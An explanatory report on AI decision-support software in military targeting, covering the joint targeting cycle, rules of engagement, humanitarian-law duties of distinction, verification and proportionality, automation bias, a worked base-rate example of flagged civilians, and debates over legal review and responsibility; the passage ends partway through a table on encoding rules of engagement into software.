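# Military AI decision-support tools: rules of engagement, the law of war and commanders' trust

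## How a strike is decided and where the software comes in

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information or options for a human who makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to plan supply, maintenance and medical care, and also to help decide which people or places to attack, which weapon to use, and how much likely harm to civilians to accept. The software does not fire weapons; a commander, or an officer acting on the commander's authority, approves the strike and is responsible for it.

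Computers have helped with these decisions for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. Newer systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard for anyone to trace how they get from input to output.

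Systems also differ in whether they indicate something (a vehicle in a video), predict something (where a column of troops will be tomorrow) or recommend something (a target, or a plan for attacking it). One product may do all of these or only one, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The difference matters to the person at the screen because an analyst can compare a flagged vehicle with the picture, but a recommended target may rest on dozens of inferences that never appear on the display. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that using the word "support" assumes the software helps. In this report, the word describes the software's role without implying that it performs that role well.

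The public record is fullest on the Maven Smart System, a US platform whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, now use it. The US Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate it.

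### The targeting cycle

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine manual on joint targeting, divides the work of choosing and attacking targets into six phases. Staffs may run several phases at once or go back to an earlier one. NATO and other forces use similar schemes. A hypothetical campaign to stop an enemy firing ballistic missiles at a port shows how the phases fit together.

A strike decision begins with the joint force commander, who directs all the services in an operation. The commander states what the campaign should achieve and issues targeting guidance that sets out which targets come first, how units must identify them, who may validate a target and who may approve the target list. Software does little at this stage so far. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in setting aims more an aspiration than a practice, though computer wargames may indirectly shape a commander's thinking.

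Analysts then develop targets by breaking an enemy capability down into its parts. In the manual's example, a missile force consists of mobile launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and the roads that connect them. The analysts assess how much each part contributes to the whole and how easily an attack could disable it. Destroying a fuel store may achieve little, for example, if the enemy holds a month's reserve elsewhere. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder for intelligence, planning notes and legal information.

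Software has changed this step most, because the armed forces collect far more data than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. According to the explainer, Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each one. The platform also combines radar tracks, intercepted signals, video and documents on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

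Other functions rank what the sensors have found. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have Maven list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and sort them by strategic importance. Some systems rank people. They compare a person's habits (movements, contacts, phone use) with those of suspected fighters and nominate the person if the patterns match. Israel's Lavender, which the army used in Gaza, is the best-known system of this kind. An analyst can check a box drawn around a launcher by looking at the image, but a high score for a man's phone records is an inference about who he is, which a photograph can't confirm.

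The next step is verification, which consists of vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies review a candidate target and describe the risk and uncertainty involved. Vetting is optional, and its result does not bind the commander. Because the agencies cannot vet everything, *JP 3-60* advises commanders to reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise. Validation is a check, usually by a board, that the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list, which protects them only if someone has entered them on it. In Maven, human analysts review the labels that the models attach, and CSIS describes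 the process as quick. However, the 2018 manual already treated the capacity for careful vetting as limited, and software that produces more candidates does not by itself provide more people to vet them.

The next step is choosing a weapon, which the US military calls weaponeering. Specialists enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle from which a weapon would arrive, and a model estimates the likely damage or the number of weapons needed. These models long predate machine learning. Maven also ranks the aircraft or other units that could carry out the attack by time to strike, distance and fuel. The manual warns against reusing an estimate in different circumstances, because small changes in the target can change the result.

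Trained staff also prepare a collateral damage estimate for each weapon under consideration, forecasting the civilian harm the strike would cause. If the missile launcher stands beside a row of houses, a smaller bomb may lower the estimate. Blanchard and Bruun note that some commentators hope AI will improve these forecasts by mapping water, power and other infrastructure around a target. The estimate helps the commander judge proportionality (whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage), but *JP 3-60* forbids basing that judgement on numbers alone. If the estimate exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

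Being on a target list does not make something lawful to attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* states this explicitly and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Military lawyers advise the commander, who makes the decision. Software is starting to appear at this stage too. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that helps staff choose a munition.

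The next step is the commander's approval. For planned strikes, the commander normally receives a draft list of targets in order of priority, often longer than the available aircraft and missiles can cover, and accepts, rejects or changes it. Long before machine learning was added, commanders were approving other people's work, most of which they could not personally check. Complaints that AI has removed the commander from the details should be judged against that practice.

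Software now drafts much of what the commander sees at this point. Maven can propose courses of action, each with a unit, a line of attack and a munition. It also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let an officer question the data in ordinary English, get help with uploaded documents or ask what pattern connects thousands of detections. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer type of tool that relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little prompting.

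Checks continue after a target is approved because the situation may change. A launcher may have moved, or a family may have camped next to it. Units plan the mission in detail, and before they strike they need positive identification, which means being as certain as the rules of engagement require that the person or object is a lawful target. Software helps track the target and can alert an operator when a wanted person's phone reaches a certain address. For fleeting targets, staff compress most of the targeting cycle into a drill called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The checks for legality and collateral damage still apply, but according to the manual, staff may know less about such a target than about a planned one, and approval may be much shorter for an aircraft with its own sensors and weapons.

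The last step is assessment, in which analysts confirm where the weapon landed, estimate the damage and advise on whether to strike again. Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so the assessment from one cycle feeds directly into the next. A mistake about what a building was, or whether it was destroyed, can also carry over into the next cycle.

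### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person may watch and be able to stop it, but the weapon can operate without that person. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. With a decision-support system, a human selects the particular target and orders the attack. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

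An American Patriot air-defence missile battery, with the same crew, can be either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting and on the orders that govern it. Its radar and computers detect and select incoming objects in both manual and "auto-fire" modes. In manual mode the operator decides whether to fire, while in auto-fire mode the system engages the object on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that regulators should look at how people and machine share the work in each use, as well as the type of equipment.

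The difference can also shrink when the person approving strikes gives them little scrutiny. "Human in the loop" means that nothing is struck until a person approves it. The phrase applies whether an officer spends an hour with the evidence or just presses a button because the target list is long.

### Rules of engagement

Modern rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority about when, where, against whom and with whose approval a military unit may use force. They do not assign missions or teach tactics. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a Cambridge textbook, gives an early example from Bunker Hill in 1775, where an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes, though the chapter calls this order "too clear and too brief to qualify".

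National authorities issue rules of engagement, or an international body such as the United Nations does so with the agreement of the countries that supply the troops. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which military lawyers from four countries wrote for general use, notes that some states treat the rules as guidance and others as binding commands. A rule may permit an action, forbid it, or reserve it for a named level of command. Under the handbook's method, a commander has no authority to take a measure that the rules do not mention, except in self-defence. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not go beyond them.

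These orders reflect both law and policy. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, comes from treaties and custom, and no government can loosen it by giving an order. Policy is what a government chooses within the law. Cole and colleagues mention states that accept less incidental civilian harm than the law allows. Suppose that hitting the launcher beside the houses would be lawful, but the government wants no civilian deaths in this campaign. The rules of engagement might then let only the most senior commander in the theatre approve a strike expected to kill a civilian. A captain who ordered the strike anyway could comply with the law of war and still disobey orders. But a rule that allowed attacks on every vehicle on a certain road would not make it lawful to destroy an ambulance there.

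Allies often fight under different rules, so two officers looking at the same recommendation may have different permissions. Outsiders seldom know what those permissions are. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, omits important parts of the US standing rules because they are secret, and most countries classify their rules for live operations. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell from a report of a strike whether a hasty approval broke the rules.

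### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tests West Point cadets for this bias, describes two kinds of error that it causes. A commission error means acting on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher, and the analyst confirms the label even though the screen clearly shows a water tanker. An omission error means failing to act because no alert came. For example, a bus stops next to a missile launcher, the software does not flag it, and an operator who is watching the alerts instead of the video lets the strike go ahead.

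Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. This was algorithm aversion only if the crew disbelieved the system, rather than misread its display.

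Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Suppose a detector is right about launchers 19 times in 20 in open desert but only 13 times in 20 under trees. An analyst who accepts most of the desert detections after a short look but insists on a second source for the forest ones has calibrated trust, though the analyst will still sometimes be wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that an analyst with strong automation bias cannot also be averse to algorithms, but that one without the bias is not necessarily averse to them.

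All these definitions compare what a person did with how good the advice was, so the speed of a decision alone proves little. An officer who approves a target within seconds may be trusting the software too much, or may be relying sensibly on a tool with a good record at that task. The officer may also be following a procedure that requires operators to accept the system's recommendations, a possibility that Kahn and colleagues raise. Any fault would then lie with whoever wrote the procedure, and better training for the officer would not fix it.

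## What humanitarian law asks of a commander who relies on software

International humanitarian law has no separate rules for commanders who use software. Governments have mandated the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to promote this law. In its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, the ICRC says that the law covers every means and method of warfare, including AI, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. A commander who acts on a software recommendation therefore has the same legal obligations as one who acts without it.

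Most of the rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds them without ratification.

### Distinction and doubt

Distinction means directing attacks only at military objectives. The people who count as such are chiefly members of the enemy's fighting forces, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may qualify when tanks are about to cross it but no longer qualify a few days later, once the front has moved.

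The commander has to judge whether the force may attack a particular person or bridge at that moment. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, splits that judgement into several decisions. The first is which class of people or things the force may lawfully attack, such as the fighters of a certain armed group. The next is whether a given man belongs to that class. If the attack comes later, someone must also decide whether the man now entering a certain house is the same man. Wolf finds few signs that states want software to choose the class. Software sorts individuals and finds them, and a mistake in either task can kill a civilian even when the legal reasoning is sound. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building.

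Software often detects what Wolf calls a proxy feature, which tends to accompany being a lawful target but doesn't make someone one. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, whatever they wear, but a uniform is a strong proxy in a conventional war between states because hardly anyone else wears it. Frequent changes of phone or address are much weaker proxies. Wolf imagines a system that combines ten weak proxies. A person who shows all ten might have a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the armed group, and a person who shows nine might have a probability of 75 or 80 per cent, depending on which is missing. A system can also learn a misleading proxy. If nearly all the fighters in its training data come from one ethnic group, it may treat that group's style of dress as a sign of membership and flag civilians who dress the same way.

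Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article gives a numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood the rule about people to apply only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's law of war manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

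Even an accurate score of 90 leaves doubt, because it means that one in ten people with similar data is not a fighter. Whoever sets the score at which the software nominates people decides how much doubt the force will tolerate about everyone in the database, perhaps months before the commander sees a name. A system that looks only for signs of membership in an armed group would better serve the presumption of civilian status if it also looked for reasons to doubt, such as a clinic in a property register or children in last night's video, and displayed them beside the score.

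### Verification and other precautions

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf thinks this duty is probably also customary law, both in civil wars and in wars between states. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A force may therefore decline a check that costs a great deal and would protect almost nobody, but it may not deliberately bomb a civilian house because sparing it would be expensive.

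In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a slower model would halve the share of nominations that wrongly list a civilian as a target. If that share is now two in ten, switching models removes one civilian from the list for every ten names. If it is one in a hundred, switching removes one for every two hundred. A force might therefore have to accept a day's delay to replace the less accurate model but not the more accurate one.

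Wolf argues that the duty to verify starts well before an officer sees anything on a screen, although discussion of these tools usually centres on that officer. A force can measure how often the system is wrong, choose better proxies, raise the score that triggers a nomination, or leave some kinds of target to human analysts. Most of these choices involve a trade-off. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who show every proxy are fighters, but only half of all fighters do. A force that requires a full match misses the other half. If it accepts a match on nine-tenths of the proxies, it finds more fighters but also puts more civilians on the list.

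The officer at the screen can check a nomination by reviewing the data the software used or by bringing in information it never had. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace how a complex model reached its answer in the time operations usually allow. Reviewing the same data has another weakness, because a phone record that caused the software's error may well mislead the officer too. New information, such as a report from someone who knows the neighbourhood, is less likely to repeat the error.

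Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software can compare the expected damage from three bombs at four times of day faster than a planner can. It can also detect that a bus has stopped beside the target, but that alert helps only if it reaches someone with the authority and the time to stop the strike.

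### A worked example

Suppose that software screens 10,000 people in a district, of whom 500 are lawful targets and the rest are civilians. If it flags 90 per cent of the lawful targets and 5 per cent of the civilians, its list will contain 450 lawful targets and 475 civilians. About 51 per cent of the people on the list will therefore be civilians.

A supplier could truthfully describe this system as almost 95 per cent accurate, because it sorts 9,475 of the 10,000 people correctly. The list is still poor because civilians outnumber lawful targets by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians puts hundreds of them on it. The reliability of the flags depends on the share of lawful targets in the screened population, which statisticians call the base rate, so good results in one district do not guarantee good results in another. If the same software screened a district of the same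 size with only 100 lawful targets, it would flag 90 of them along with 495 civilians, and only 15 per cent of the flags would be right.

The term "rate of false positives" can hide this problem because it can mean either the share of civilians whom the software flags (5 per cent here) or the share of flagged people who are civilians (51 per cent here). Wolf's article uses it in both senses. A commander with a list of flagged names needs to know the second figure.

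Suppose a person then checks the flags, with error rates invented here to show the arithmetic. A careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of the right ones. A cursory reviewer, who perhaps confirms only that the person flagged is an adult man, catches 20 per cent of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of the right ones.

| | Names left on the list | Lawful targets | Civilians | Share who are lawful targets |
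|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 925 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| After a cursory check | 821 | 441 | 380 | 54% |
| After a careful check | 500 | 405 | 95 | 81% |

A person has approved every name in the lower two rows, so both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the cursory check leaves four times as many civilians on the list as the other.

Whether the law requires the careful check depends on whether it is feasible. If the careful check takes 30 minutes per name and the cursory check takes 30 seconds, checking the list carefully takes about 460 hours of staff time instead of eight. The careful check removes 285 more civilians from the list, or one for roughly every 1.6 extra hours of work, but it also removes 36 more lawful targets. A force planning a campaign over several weeks would struggle to argue that this is infeasible, though a unit under fire would have a better case.

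Even after the careful check, almost one person in five on the list is a civilian. A commander who knows this can hardly claim to have no doubt about any one person, so the presumption of civilian status would require more evidence about each person before a strike. Wolf adds that using a method with an extremely high share of errors may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol forbids outright, if the human operator does not correct them.

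The software has still cut the search from 10,000 people to 925 and raised the share of lawful targets in the group being searched from 5 per cent to 49 per cent. That makes it a reasonable guide to where analysts should look next, but a bad basis for a strike.

### Proportionality

A commander who has verified a target may still have to leave it alone because the attack would be disproportionate. Under the Protocol, the commander has to estimate the expected civilian deaths, injuries to civilians and damage to civilian objects, along with the concrete and direct military advantage, and then decide whether the harm would be excessive in relation to that advantage. Three expected civilian deaths might be acceptable for stopping a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but excessive for destroying an empty truck.

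Software can help with the estimates, such as how many people will be in a building at night or how long the enemy will need to repair a bridge. But civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so no calculation can show how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify. A program that labelled an attack "proportionate" would be applying a weighting that someone had chosen or that was derived from past strikes, some of which may have been unlawful.

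### The reasonable commander

The law judges these decisions by the standard of the reasonable military commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. It is based on the information that was reasonably available before the attack, and a bad result does not by itself prove a bad decision. The case of Lothar Rendulic is a well-known precedent. Rendulic, a German general, laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. He was mistaken, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his judgement was honest on the information he had.

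The modern standard requires more of a commander than honesty. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) stress that the lawfulness of an attack can depend on what the commander knew or should have known. For a commander who relies on software, that includes what the system does, how well it performs in conditions like those of the attack, and how old its data are. Woodcock and Dorsey apply this point to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, arguing that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier.

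Relying on a system is most clearly unreasonable when nobody in the force has measured how often it is wrong at the task. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system without understanding its behaviour well enough. It is also unreasonable to trust a detector in a city when its makers tested it only in the desert, or to approve a strike when the video on the next screen contradicts the system's label.

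Lack of time is a harder case. A commander with two minutes to stop an incoming attack cannot make every check, and the law requires only those that are "feasible". But a headquarters that sets a quota of hundreds of strikes a day creates its own shortage of time. Human Rights Watch maintains that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. This seems right for planned strikes, because otherwise a force could escape the duty to verify by speeding up.

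Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the standard of reasonableness may gradually weaken. Judges and military lawyers work out what is reasonable partly from what trained commanders normally do. If approving targets within seconds becomes normal, a commander who does so may start to look reasonable, and fewer precautions may count as feasible. They add that this would not release anyone from the underlying duties.

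The standard can also count against a commander who refuses to use software. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander must direct forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets". If a tested tool reliably spots civilians whom analysts miss, a commander who leaves it off might be failing to take a feasible precaution.

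A programme at Harvard Law School has tried to describe what the responsible person's mind must be doing for reliance to be acceptable. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, use its "cognitive agency" framework. A person exercises cognitive agency by carrying out the mental work that a legal duty involves both conscientiously, which means knowing what the duty requires, and intentionally, which means setting out to fulfil it in good faith. Lewis and Wiheba apply the idea to relief work, but their five questions transfer easily to targeting. For a strike on a missile launcher beside a row of houses, they would run as follows:

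1. Which duties apply, and what are they for? Here they include verification and proportionality, which protect the people in the houses.
2. What mental tasks do those duties involve? Someone must decide whether the object is a launcher, who is at home, and whether the harm would be excessive.
3. What part would the software play in each task?
4. Would relying on it help or hinder the purpose of the duty?
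5. Could the responsible person still understand the output, question it and take responsibility for the decision?

Lewis and Wiheba's third question is whether officials would treat an output as background information, as a presumptive recommendation or as decisive. The question is useful because the same yellow box on a screen could be any of these, depending on a unit's habits. The framework does not define how much cognitive agency is "sufficient", so two lawyers could apply it to the same headquarters and disagree.

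### The argument that numbers displace judgement

Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and Taylor Woodcock, three scholars of international law, have argued in separate and joint papers that software threatens the judgement that proportionality requires. Dorsey's version in *Proportionality under Pressure* comes down to four steps:

1. Civilian lives and military advantage share no unit, so the law leaves the comparison to a reasonable commander who knows the circumstances of the particular attack.
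2. Software turns parts of that comparison into numbers, such as a casualty estimate, which it derives largely from past data.
3. Commanders who receive a number tend to defer to it or to settle near it, especially under time pressure. Over the years they may lose the skill of judging without one.
4. A force that relies on such numbers will therefore approve some attacks because the figures permit them, without anyone having judged whether the harm would be excessive.

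Few military lawyers would dispute the opening premise, and American doctrine already forbids basing the decision on numbers alone. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), a later article by Dorsey, traces the use of numbers back to the Vietnam War. It also argues that commanders must exhaust every feasible precaution before they ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. If a casualty estimate arrives early, staff may reverse this order and ask whether ten deaths are acceptable before they ask how to avoid them.

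Dorsey's main numerical example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the US military and some of its allies have used to set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher level. Below the cut-off, the law still required an officer to make a full judgement about whether the strike was proportionate. Dorsey argues that the cut-off made any number of deaths below it look acceptable in advance. The example supports this argument only if officers treated the cut-off as permission, which is a factual claim about how they behaved.

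The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the least certain. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal scholars often assume without evidence that commanders will defer to machines, and don't consider that people may distrust machines when the stakes are high. His experiment with two colleagues found no automation bias. Anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first number one hears, is a separate effect, and a human analyst's estimate can also cause it. Software may make it worse by supplying more numbers, supplying them sooner, and making them look more precise.

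The kind of output the commander receives also matters. In an earlier article, introduced in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023), Woodcock distinguishes tools that recommend whether an attack is proportionate from tools that only supply information. She rejects the first kind because they compare the attack statistically with other cases, while the law requires a judgement on the particular attack. She is more guarded about the second kind, warning that unreliable or biased data can still shape the commander's reasoning. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, applies a similar concern to distinction and precautions, arguing that AI makes the open-ended parts of targeting law more mechanical.

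The main reply is that better information can make commanders more careful. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army base and a city. Without a model, a commander knows that bombing it will harm civilians but can only guess how long the power will be off or which hospitals and water pumps will fail. Software that models the grid can estimate the length of the outage and show which districts would lose water. The commander can then look for a way to cut power to the base alone. Harm that once seemed too remote to foresee also becomes foreseeable, so a commander who ignores the forecast has less of an excuse. In Geairon's view, such tools create no new legal duties but raise the level of diligence that existing duties require.

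Geairon also describes where the models fail. In a war, people patch cables together and carry aid along informal routes that no database contains. A strike near a school may close it for months and deprive families of a shelter and a meeting place, but a model that counts deaths and damaged buildings will record little of this. A commander given a precise forecast may forget these omissions.

The two positions overlap more than they first appear to. Dorsey concedes that decision-support tools can help prevent violations, and Geairon agrees that a technical output can crowd out legal reasoning. Both would accept a model of the power grid as help in estimating harm, but would not let it decide whether the harm is excessive. They differ mainly in what they expect busy headquarters to do. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* takes the more pessimistic view, citing reports from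 Gaza that such systems can make unlawful harm worse in some circumstances.

### Lawful strikes and the erosion of restraint

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that humanitarian law has always operated alongside limits that do not appear in any treaty. The law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges a force to attack a lawful target. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law would allow, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and often because they could not find or strike every target. This argument would hold even if the software were accurate and every commander careful.

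Software removes one of those limits. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Suppose each strike would kill two civilians and be proportionate on its own. The human process would lead to 200 civilian deaths in a year and the faster one to more than 36,000, all from lawful attacks. Proportionality does not prevent this because commanders apply it one attack at a time. Shereshevsky expects the effect to be worst where the two sides hate each other, since moral and political restraint is weakest there.

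The arithmetic works only if a shortage of known targets limits how much a force can strike. An air force with bombs for 20 strikes a day gains little from a list of 50 targets, except a better choice among them. It might even do less harm, because the duty to prefer whichever of two similar targets endangers civilians less has more effect when there are more targets to choose from. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical and offers no data. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would keep striking as many targets as their analysts could handle.

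As one remedy, he and Shany discuss a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that such software supports. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky sees problems with both. Somebody would have to define a high-value target, and an enemy would have a reason to hide its fighters among civilians.

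Dorsey's objection to the casualty cut-off also applies to a fixed legal ceiling. If officers came to treat the ceiling as an allowance, they might approve any strike below it. Shany and Shereshevsky's proposal would have to require the ordinary judgement about each strike as well, since a strike below the ceiling could still be unlawful.

### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, which the article does not bind, reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs such a review.

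The case against legal review of such software starts from the ordinary meaning of "means of warfare", which is a weapon or a weapon system. Software that draws a box on a map does not injure anyone. A person decides whether to attack and then uses a bomb that has had its own review. Armies do not send binoculars, maps or staff handbooks for legal review, and a broad reading of the article might extend the requirement to every spreadsheet at headquarters.

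The case for review rests on what the software does in practice. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that these systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, so calling them mere aids understates their influence. The treaty article on weapon reviews also covers methods of warfare, meaning ways of fighting. Wolf applies that term to a procedure that uses proxies to sort people into targets and non-targets, together with the operators who check the results. On this view, a state that changes how it picks the people it attacks has adopted a new method, even if its bombs are the same. Some national practice also extends review beyond munitions. Australia's 2005 instruction on weapon reviews, for example, listed "targeting devices" among weapons.

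It makes more sense for a review to treat the whole procedure as the method, not just the software. In the worked example, the same software produced a list that was 46 per cent civilian with one kind of human check and 19 per cent civilian with another. A lawyer who examined only the code could not tell which list a commander would receive. The review would also have to cover the nomination score, the staffing and the time allowed for each name. A new model or a lower score could make the review out of date, so the state would need to decide which changes require a new one.

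A state that rejects this reading of Article 36 still has other duties. The people who plan attacks must take feasible precautions, and they can hardly do so without knowing how often the system is wrong. A team of lawyers and engineers can examine the system before a war if the state conducts a review, but otherwise the work may fall to a commander in the middle of a campaign who has neither the test data nor the time. International talks have done little to settle the matter. Blanchard and Bruun note that discussions of autonomous weapons leave out or barely explore the issues specific to decision support.

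### Responsibility for a wrong output

Suppose a commander approves a strike on one of the wrongly flagged people. The software cannot bear legal responsibility, so the question is which people and institutions do.

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. A government cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming a supplier. But mistakenly killing a civilian may be lawful if the force took every feasible precaution and the commander reasonably believed the person was a fighter. The family may then have no claim under the Protocol.

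Criminal law requires more for a conviction, because attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional. A commander who honestly believed a false label did not intend to attack a civilian. The law is less clear about a commander who attacked knowing that half the names on the list were wrong. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for this crime, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their own statute more narrowly. Superiors can also be guilty if they failed to act when they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that subordinates were committing violations. That rule helps little if each subordinate made an honest mistake.

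The people most seriously at fault may be far from the strike. The duty to verify binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the planners can reasonably include an officer who lowers the score needed to nominate a target or cuts the review to 30 seconds. The case is weaker against a civilian engineer who trained the model years earlier for general use, although domestic law or the supplier's contract may provide a remedy.

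Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI leaves legal responsibility in place but makes it harder to assign, because it becomes difficult to trace what information people had and how they reached their judgement. Geairon therefore wants forces to record how decision-makers interpreted and weighed their information. To investigate a wrongful death in the worked example, investigators would need the person's score, the software version, the data behind the flag, and a log of what the reviewer opened and for how long. With those records, they could tell whether a careful reviewer had misjudged a hard case or a headquarters had given the reviewer only 30 seconds. If the force recorded only the commander's approval, the commander may be the only person investigators can question.

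## Writing rules of engagement into software and testing the result

Software that keeps a log for investigators to use after someone has died could also delay a bad approval beforehand, if someone has turned the rules of engagement into conditions a program can test. Some rules are easy to translate into such conditions, while others barely translate at all.

Rules of engagement differ between operations, but they usually cover the same ground. The examples in this table are invented.

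| Part of the rules | Example | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target types | Missile launchers, but not bridges | Check the label against a list as a fixed rule, but only estimate whether the label is right |
| Hostile act | Someone shells a base | Estimate where the fire came from; a person confirms |
| Hostile intent | A boat speeds towards a warship | Measure course and speed, then refer the question to a person |
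| Positive identification | Two independent sources, one of them recent | Check the number and dates as a fixed rule, estimate the identity, refer the final decision |
| Area and time limits | Only north of the river, until 30 June | Check as a fixed rule |
| No-strike list | No attack on a listed hospital | Check as a fixed rule, against the list as it stands |
| Civilian-harm threshold | Above five expected deaths, ask the theatre commander | Estimate the harm, compare it with the threshold, refer proportionality to a person |
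| Approving authority | A colonel or above | Check as a fixed rule |

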